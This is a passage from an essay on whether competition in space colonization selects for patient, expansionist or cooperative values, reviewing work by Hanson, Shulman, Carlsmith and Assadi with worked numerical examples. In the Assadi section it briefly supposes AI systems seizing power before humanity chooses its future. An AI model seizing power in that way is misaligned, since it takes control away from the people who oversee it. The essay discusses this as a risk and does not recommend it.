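Hanson's *Future Discounts* considers a much later time, when every galaxy has an owner and the remaining question is how fast the owners use up their resources. If property is secure and resources don't decay, actors with high discount rates dominate activity at first, followed by those with low rates.

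For example, suppose impatient actors own 99% of a galaxy's stored energy and use 1% of what they have left each year. Patient actors own the other 1% and use 0.01% of theirs. At first the impatient account for 99.99% of all activity. After 464 years the two groups own equal amounts of energy, but the impatient still use 100 times as much each year. The patient become the more active group only after about 930 years, and by year 2,000 the impatient have almost disappeared. Which group dominates therefore depends on the date. If most of the energy has gone by the time patient actors dominate, they will have a long future but rather little energy to use in it.

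### Patient values need not be selfish

Natural selection can favour unselfish actors as well as selfish ones. An actor that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. Either can wait until competition is over to pursue its goal. On this view, selection favours the actors that care most about the long run, and actors' preferences about their own near future gradually lose influence.

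Two obstacles have limited selection for patience in the past. Animals can't work backwards from a distant goal, so evolution had to give them direct drives to eat, mate and compete. Children also inherit their parents' values unreliably, and a foundation's new staff may not share its founder's aims. AI systems would face neither obstacle if they could plan well and pass on their goals exactly.

The argument implies that kindness need not be a handicap, but not that kindness is likely. Helping people alive now can also put an altruist at a disadvantage. An altruist that gives away 1% of its wealth every year falls behind a rival that saves the money, exactly as if the altruist's discount rate were 1 percentage point higher. Selection through saving would therefore favour altruists that let present suffering continue so that they could do more later.

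### Taxes, theft and war

Patient actors can still catch up when a danger affects everyone equally. If thieves take 1% of everybody's wealth each year, the ratio between patient and impatient fortunes still changes at the same speed. But the danger shortens how far ahead it makes sense to plan. In *Future Discounts*, Hanson imagines a 1% chance of theft every million years. After a billion years, the owner would have less than one chance in 10,000 of still having the property, so it might as well use most of it sooner. Losing 1% every million years to taxes or guarding has the same effect. The last activity in a galaxy might take place where theft is hardest, such as on matter sent away on a long, secret orbit.

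Redistribution, by contrast, slows the process. Suppose 1% of the population is patient, with discount rates 2 points below everyone else's, and the government takes 2% of all wealth each year and shares it out equally. If people keep spending a share of their wealth equal to their discount rate, the patient group's share of total wealth stops rising at 10%. With a tax of 0.5%, it would reach 75%. Hanson sees no selection effect that would make a galaxy's government patient, so its policy could hold back even the most patient owners indefinitely.

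War is a particular threat to a lone saver. If a single fund starts with 1% of all wealth and has a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything, it has a 32% chance of lasting the 230 years it needs at a 2-point gap. With a gap of 0.1 points, it would need 4,600 years and would almost certainly fail. Hundreds of separate funds would be much safer as a group, as long as one war couldn't destroy them all.

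Patience can also make an owner a target for extortion. Suppose a ruler demands 10 units now and threatens to take one unit a year forever if the owner refuses. An owner with a 20% discount rate values the threatened loss at only 5 units and refuses, while an owner with a 1% rate values it at 100 units and pays. A ruler who knew this would demand more from patient owners, and the extra payments could cancel the benefit of saving.

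Owners can also change their aims. If a patient fund has a 0.1% chance each year of passing to impatient trustees, that alone cancels the advantage of a discount rate 0.1 percentage points below its rivals'. AI systems that preserved a founder's instructions could prevent such changes. This is one way they might make selection for patience much stronger than it has ever been.

### Would faster growth speed things up?

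Faster growth doesn't by itself help patient actors overtake others, because everyone's wealth grows faster. In the fast economy described earlier, capital doubles every year until it uses most of the Sun's output after about 35 years. Over that period, a 2-point gap in growth rates raises the patient actors' share only from 1% to 2%. A rival that started growing one year earlier would gain just as much, so luck and timing would matter far more than thrift.

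The result is different if impatient people spend a fixed share of their income rather than of their wealth. Suppose they spend a tenth of their returns while patient people reinvest everything. At a 5% return, patient people who start with 1% of all wealth need about 920 years to own half. If capital doubles every year, they need only 66 years, but the boom would end before then, when they owned just 10%.

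Very fast minds could shorten the process much more. If they think a thousand times faster than people and discount by subjective time, a gap of 2 percentage points per subjective year would bring parity in 84 days. Minds that didn't discount at all, or that discounted by calendar time, would probably win.

For most owners, though, compounding may be too slow to affect who claims the stars. After 230 years, even the fastest probes would have covered only 230 light years of a galaxy 100,000 light years across. Nearly every star would still be unclaimed, but the probes already on their way would need no more money from home. Those who were owners when the first probes launched might therefore determine who got the rest, unless the frontier selected for patience, as Hanson's model of colonization predicts.

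If people held secure claims they could sell, a patient buyer could acquire most of the distant stars from impatient owners almost immediately instead of saving for centuries. A ban on such sales would leave patient actors with only the slower method of saving, and the first division of space might last for thousands of years.

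## Selection for expansionist values at the frontier

Saving takes centuries to move wealth towards patient actors, but selection at the frontier could be much harsher. A colonist who falls behind finds the next stars taken and cannot gain them by saving more later. After enough generations of probes, the colonists at the outer edge should be descendants of whoever travelled fastest, whatever most of the first colonists wanted. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson works out how those descendants would behave.

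### The leading edge

In the model, a probe lands at an oasis, such as a star system, and spends s years building a colony there. The colony then turns its resources into new probes, which fly a distance x at speed v to fresh oases, where the cycle repeats. Ignoring braking time, each cycle takes T = s + x/v years.

Let R(s) be the colony's resources after s years and C the cost of each probe, so the colony launches R/C probes. Let A(x) be the number of probes that must leave for one, on average, to survive a flight of length x. The expected number of survivors is then

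G = R(s)/(C × A(x))

The lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. Colonists at the leading edge choose how long to stay, how far to go and which type of probe to use to maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

If G were below 1, the lineage would die out. If it were above 1, the colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still replace themselves, and their faster-moving descendants would overtake the supposed leading edge. G therefore equals 1 at the true leading edge, so on average only one probe from each settled system founds a new colony, however many the system launches.

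In the earlier example, a colony starts with a thousandth of the price of a probe, doubles its capital every year and loses half of its remaining probes every ten light years. Suppose that growth instead slows as local resources run out, and that the system can never pay for more than a million probes.

| Years at each stop | Probes launched | Distance that one should survive | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
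|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 light years | 83.4% |
| 25 | 32,000 | 150 light years | 85.7% |
| 29 | 350,000 | 184 light years | 86.4% |
| 35 | 970,000 | 199 light years | 85.0% |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 199 light years | 83.3% |

The winners stay for 29 years, launch about 350,000 probes and expect to lose all but one. A more cautious lineage might stay just as long but aim at stars 174 light years away, where two probes should survive. Its numbers would double with every generation if those stars were unclaimed. But after 10,000 light years it would be about 90 years behind the winners, who would already have taken the stars.

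Such heavy losses make tougher probes extremely valuable. If the danger is the same in every light year, halving it reduces A to its square root. By Hanson's calculation, a million probes that are twice as hard to destroy are worth a trillion ordinary ones. The colony in the example would be willing to put up to 590 times as many resources into each tougher probe.

### A narrow kind of patience

Hanson next considers an expansion that has settled into a wave of constant shape. A colonist values a landing by the expected total value of the successful landings it leads to, which are valued in the same way. In such a wave, a landing's value depends only on its position relative to the front, not its date. Colonists therefore have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

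Selection at the frontier favors actors that discount whatever falls behind it. For a fixed place, the model's yearly discount rate equals the growth rate of a colony at the moment it launches, about 44% in the example. A landing at the star the front reaches today is therefore worth 36% less if it comes a year late, and about 99% less if it comes ten years late. But a landing at the front in 1,000 years, 864 light years further out, is worth the same as a landing at the front today.

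A patient actor in the ordinary sense would value a thriving planet in a million years about as much as one today, wherever it was. A colonist at the leading edge would give that future planet almost no weight unless it helped the front. The same colonist might fund a million-year research programme whose results would still be useful at the front. The results could arrive by radio, because light travels faster than the colonisation wave. A message sent from 100 light years behind the front would catch up after about 735 years. Hanson suggests his result may bear on research, although his model keeps technology fixed.

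The hypothesis is that patience leads actors to race, whereas in this model the race determines which actors are at the frontier. It selects for patience about staying in front, but not about anything else. A colony would use up its star to launch slightly faster, even if that ruined the system for the next billion years.

### Life at the edge and behind it

Hanson's chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes how frontier colonists might live a million years from now. Their lives are "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, because colonies grow as fast as they can and spend almost nothing on comfort. A probe might carry a single mind or the information to build trillions of them. Colonists readily accept dangers that strike probes independently, since those average out across a wide frontier, but they are warier of dangers that threaten a whole region. Hanson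 thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

The rule of one surviving probe applies to a flat front. On a growing sphere there is more space to fill at each step, so colonists stay longer and fly more slowly to let more probes survive. They also slow down at the edge of the galaxy to build up supplies for the empty space ahead, and dwarf galaxies become valuable places to restock.

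Colonists who fall behind take bigger gambles, because only unusual luck can return them to the front. They would give up a middling speed for a chance at a much higher one, even at the risk of a much lower one. Some lineages might also cooperate closely, keeping outsiders away and never sending two of their probes to the same star. Selection at the frontier can thus favour cooperation within a group as well as rivalry between groups.

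In the 1998 model, colonists who are left behind rush to catch up with the front, and the region they leave resembles a forest after a wildfire. The 2008 chapter adds settlers who stay. If a lineage leaves a tiny share of its capital at a few stops, the people there can develop those systems and then spread to deserted ones nearby. Invaders would use more resources than they gained, so the settlers could keep the region indefinitely. Such regions would eventually make up most of settled space.

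Hanson says the race selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind. In the example, a lineage that left a millionth of its capital at every stop would slow down by about one part in 100 million, which would add eleven hours to a crossing of the Milky Way. The settlers' aims could therefore be almost anything, and arbitrary decisions about who stays may shape most of the galaxy more than the values the race selects for.

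Hanson assumes that colonists pass on their behaviour reliably, that they differ enough for selection to act on them, and that the race lasts for many generations. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants.

The selection argument's weakest assumption is that settlement takes many generations. With hops of 184 light years, crossing the Milky Way takes about 540 generations, which is enough for substantial selection. But Hanson also assumes that no probe can reliably and quickly fly a million light years in one voyage. Sandberg's energy calculations suggest that a single solar system could send probes directly to every reachable star. If those probes survived the trip, the first generation or two would settle nearly everything, and their launchers' values would matter far more than selection along the way.

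A strong authority could also prevent the race from starting. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun any colony that broke the rules. Hanson argues that once growth slows, the fastest colonists move out of reach of the authority's threats and rewards. An AI system aboard every probe could enforce the rules for longer, since it would travel with the colonists.

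### Racing first and enjoying the stars later

In 2012, Shulman answered Hanson's 1998 paper with an imaginary contest between two civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both set out at about the same time, from nearby places, into an otherwise empty universe.

Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. This requires patience, because the Eudaimonians must put off nearly everything they value for billions of years. An actor with even a slight pure time preference would stop much sooner.

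The Eudaimonians' probes must carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. Every probe already needs an AI system, star maps and an enormous store of technical knowledge. Shulman guesses that the instruction would add perhaps a billionth to this data, and that the data would be a small part of the probe. The probe might then travel one part in a trillion slower. While the Locusts covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions with dust would matter far more.

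The instruction doesn't have to specify a good life in advance. It could tell the probes to obey later orders that travelled behind the frontier, so the people at home could keep working out what they wanted while the race continued.

The argument depends on the accessible universe being finite. In endless space, the faster side, however small its advantage, would eventually get around the slower one and take everything beyond it. In our universe, the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so selection has to stop at some point.

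Copying errors could still turn Eudaimonians into Locusts as they spread. But machines can check copies of their instructions against one another, so Shulman expects substantive changes to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth. If he is right, the race can select only among the values that colonists started with.

Shulman also expects waste to fall as the universe fills up. Early in the race, a small gain in speed can lead to a huge number of extra colonies, so the Eudaimonians might dismantle whole systems to get it. Near the end, few places remain to be won, so they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. They could cut back on waste well before that.

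In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that a group that controlled a large part of the early frontier could keep a large part of the unburned resources. But it would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use its systems only once they were too far behind to affect the front, which he said would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human that patient. That seems right for a single probe with a fixed goal, but it is less clear for a civilisation whose colonies can revise their plans, particularly if they discount hyperbolically.

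Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to put happiness on a probe when a simpler machine that only copied itself would be cheaper. Shulman thought the simpler machine was more likely to struggle for support, because sending the first probes takes a great many resources and few people would rally behind a machine that did nothing but spread. A probe that promised scientific information, protection or a civilisation worth having would attract far more support.

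### How large a handicap is too large?

Suppose the two civilisations start d light years apart, and the slower one's speed is lower by a share p. When the faster civilisation has travelled D light years, the slower one has travelled pD less. On the side facing away from its rival, the slower one began with a lead of d. It loses even that side once pD is greater than d, so the critical handicap is

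p = d/D

For rivals 10 light years apart that travel 10 billion light years, this is one part in a billion. The table shows what the slower side would keep if galaxies were evenly spread, space didn't expand and chance played no part.

| Speed handicap | Distance lost over 10 billion light years | Slower side's share of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 49.96% |
| One in 10 billion | 1 light year | 46% |
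| One in a billion | 10 light years | 12.5% |
| One in 100 million | 100 light years | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 10,000 light years | about one part in 8 billion |

Shulman's estimate is a thousand times below the critical value, so his conclusion holds even if he is wrong by a factor of 100. But the share falls quickly beyond that value. If the hops in the earlier example could continue between galaxies, a lineage could spend only about one ten-millionth of its capital on other things at each stop before it reached a handicap of one in a billion, compared with almost 1% within a single galaxy. Spending a millionth, which delayed a lineage by eleven hours in the Milky Way, would leave it with only 0.01% of the wider universe.

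Rivals from the same solar system might start only a few light hours apart, which lowers the critical handicap to less than one in 10 trillion. Even Shulman's tiny penalty would then be too large in a perfectly regular race, but no real race would be that regular. A probe near the speed of light covers 0.01 light years in less than four days, and neither side could time its launches and landings that precisely over billions of years.

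The launch date probably matters more than the cargo. A ten-year head start makes up for a handicap of one in a billion over the whole distance. If the Eudaimonians spent a century deciding what a good life is before they launched, they would lose about 100 light years, or 10,000 times the distance they lose by following Shulman's instruction. Even a patient actor might therefore have to launch first and rely on later orders to improve the plan.

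### Rivals that enjoy the race

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates two problems that discussions of competition often mix up. In the first, competition leaves everybody worse off than they could have been, as when two groups waste resources in a race that both would like to slow down. Competitors can solve this by coordinating. In the second, good values remain at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards.

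Locusts, the main example of the second problem, want to consume resources as fast as possible, so they have nothing to gain from agreeing to slow down. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could make such an agreement with the Eudaimonians, because it would prefer to save some galaxies as matter for paperclips. A Locust would burn a whole galaxy if that made the next trip 1% faster. A Eudaimonian would then have to destroy the resources it was racing for or lose the race.

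The contest formula used earlier shows how much this could matter. Two ordinary rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value and make an average net gain of a quarter. A Locust doesn't count its spending as a loss. If it spends half of the prize's value, its rival does best to spend 21% of that value, which gives it a 29% chance of winning and an average net gain of less than 9%. If the Locust spends as much as the prize is worth, its rival does best to stay out.

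Shulman's reply deals well with the burden of carrying good values but less well with Locusts that burn everything. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts as long as each star system they burn helps them win many others. If burning more always gives an advantage, the Eudaimonians either fall behind or arrive with little left to enjoy. If probes soon reach a practical speed limit, burning more achieves almost nothing and the Eudaimonians' disadvantage disappears. Carlsmith says the answer depends on details of space travel in which he isn't an expert.

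He lists other ways in which good values might lose:

- An actor that won't lie or steal faces rivals that will.
- The most effective strategy might itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- People with bodies need protection that machines don't.
- An actor that doesn't mind if its successors' values change saves the cost of keeping them stable.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
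- A reckless actor can move before a careful one has finished thinking, even if the reckless one would regret it on reflection.

The last of these fits the arithmetic above, where a century of thought sets an actor back far more than the cargo does. A reader of the talk likewise suggests that a race to launch could seriously disadvantage people who want to reflect.

Pure Locusts would probably never exist. Carlsmith admits that he can choose, from all possible values, whichever would beat good ones, and that a real contest might never include them. No designer has an obvious reason to build a Locust. But he also sees constant pressure toward such values, since actors that come to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that value it only as a means. If Shulman is right about copying, machines could resist this pressure within a lineage, but nobody could stop a rival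 from starting with more expansionist values.

The remedy would be to stop such actors from arising or growing strong, perhaps by banning them or by limiting colonization, reproduction and military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because the power to suppress a dangerous rival could also produce a totalitarian state or end learning and experiment. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of this prevention, at least against Locusts.

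A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks the danger is smaller. He gives about an 80% chance that space is mostly defence-dominant, and estimates that ignoring Locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. He also mentions the counterargument that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge incoming weapons. Even a perfect defence protects only stars that an actor has already reached, so it wouldn't help a slower civilisation get past a faster one that had surrounded it.

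We also don't know how bad a universe of Locusts would be. Carlsmith notes that Locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and compete with one another, and that any mind that can model itself might be conscious. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure or care about the weak. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough for people not to simply let it happen.

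### Will anyone choose the outcome?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had decided this should happen. He suggests that space colonists might similarly lose every aim except spreading.

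Assadi names three conditions that could prevent selection for expansionist values. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Independent powers could agree to forbid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for this last reason, until outsiders had ships that could reach them.

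If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance should put an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. Getting the figure below 1% would require nearly 80% confidence in each safeguard in turn. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, only that a person needs very confident views about the future to dismiss the possibility. He then multiplies the result by the chance that humanity doesn't die out and AI systems don't seize power first.

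The formula depends on its starting assumption. A race that ended after one or two generations of probes might leave the original values in place even without any of the safeguards. Assadi counts Shulman's strategy as a case of defensive advantage, because a group can turn to its own aims only once it is safe. He adds that people might also have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, and that we don't know if they would. Here patience in the ordinary sense would help actors escape selection rather than result from it.

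AI could make a chosen future easier to preserve. Assadi notes that AI systems could preserve their goals with very few errors and return to an earlier version if those goals drifted. But digital minds that competed for work could also copy and modify themselves, and so evolve much faster than people. AI could therefore strengthen both selection and the means of stopping it. A world government might stop selection, but it could become a permanent tyranny, and even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time ahead.

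### Could selection favour cooperation instead?

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* argues that evolution may produce AI systems that don't want to colonize whole galaxies. Its central example is a group of foragers whose luck varies widely. A forager who finds more food than she can use loses little by sharing it with one who found none. When their luck reverses, the one she helped can share with her, so both survive. A forager who never shares starves when she finds no food, because nobody helps her.

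The richer an actor is, the less it gives up by sharing. The paper therefore predicts that cooperation will increase with wealth, and that advanced AI systems will face the same pressure to cooperate as people do. In the terms used here, selection would make these systems satiable. If they soon gain little from more material, they will have no good reason to take an entire galaxy.

The evidence from people is mixed. In one study the paper cites, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Players reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which the paper counts as cooperation. But some studies find that people offer a smaller share as the sum grows and are more willing to lie when lying pays more.

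The argument from sharing among foragers is stronger for settled regions than for the frontier. Foragers gain from sharing because they meet again and may later need help themselves. A colony at the leading edge may never hear from its neighbours again, and it permanently loses any star it gives away. Even if most AI systems are satiable, a single resource-hungry lineage that keeps expanding after a thousand others stop will make up the whole frontier.

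The paper's discussion of reproduction suggests a similar difference. When resources are plentiful, animals tend to reproduce faster if they have few neighbours than if they have many. Long-settled regions resemble the crowded case, and unclaimed space resembles the uncrowded one. Selection might therefore produce restrained AI systems in settled regions and expansionist ones at the frontier.

The paper treats the absence of visible aliens as a possible sign that advanced societies choose restraint. Hanson suggested in 1998 that a wave of colonists instead passed through long ago, used the resources that allowed fast growth and left the rest. He predicted that astronomers might find a distant wall of new activity, a lack of resources that could support fast growth, and abandoned machinery. His 2008 chapter weakens that explanation, because even a few settlers who stayed behind would soon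 have filled the region with activity. Carlsmith thinks the most natural explanation is that life is extremely rare. If so, the empty sky is not evidence about whether selection favours restraint or expansion.
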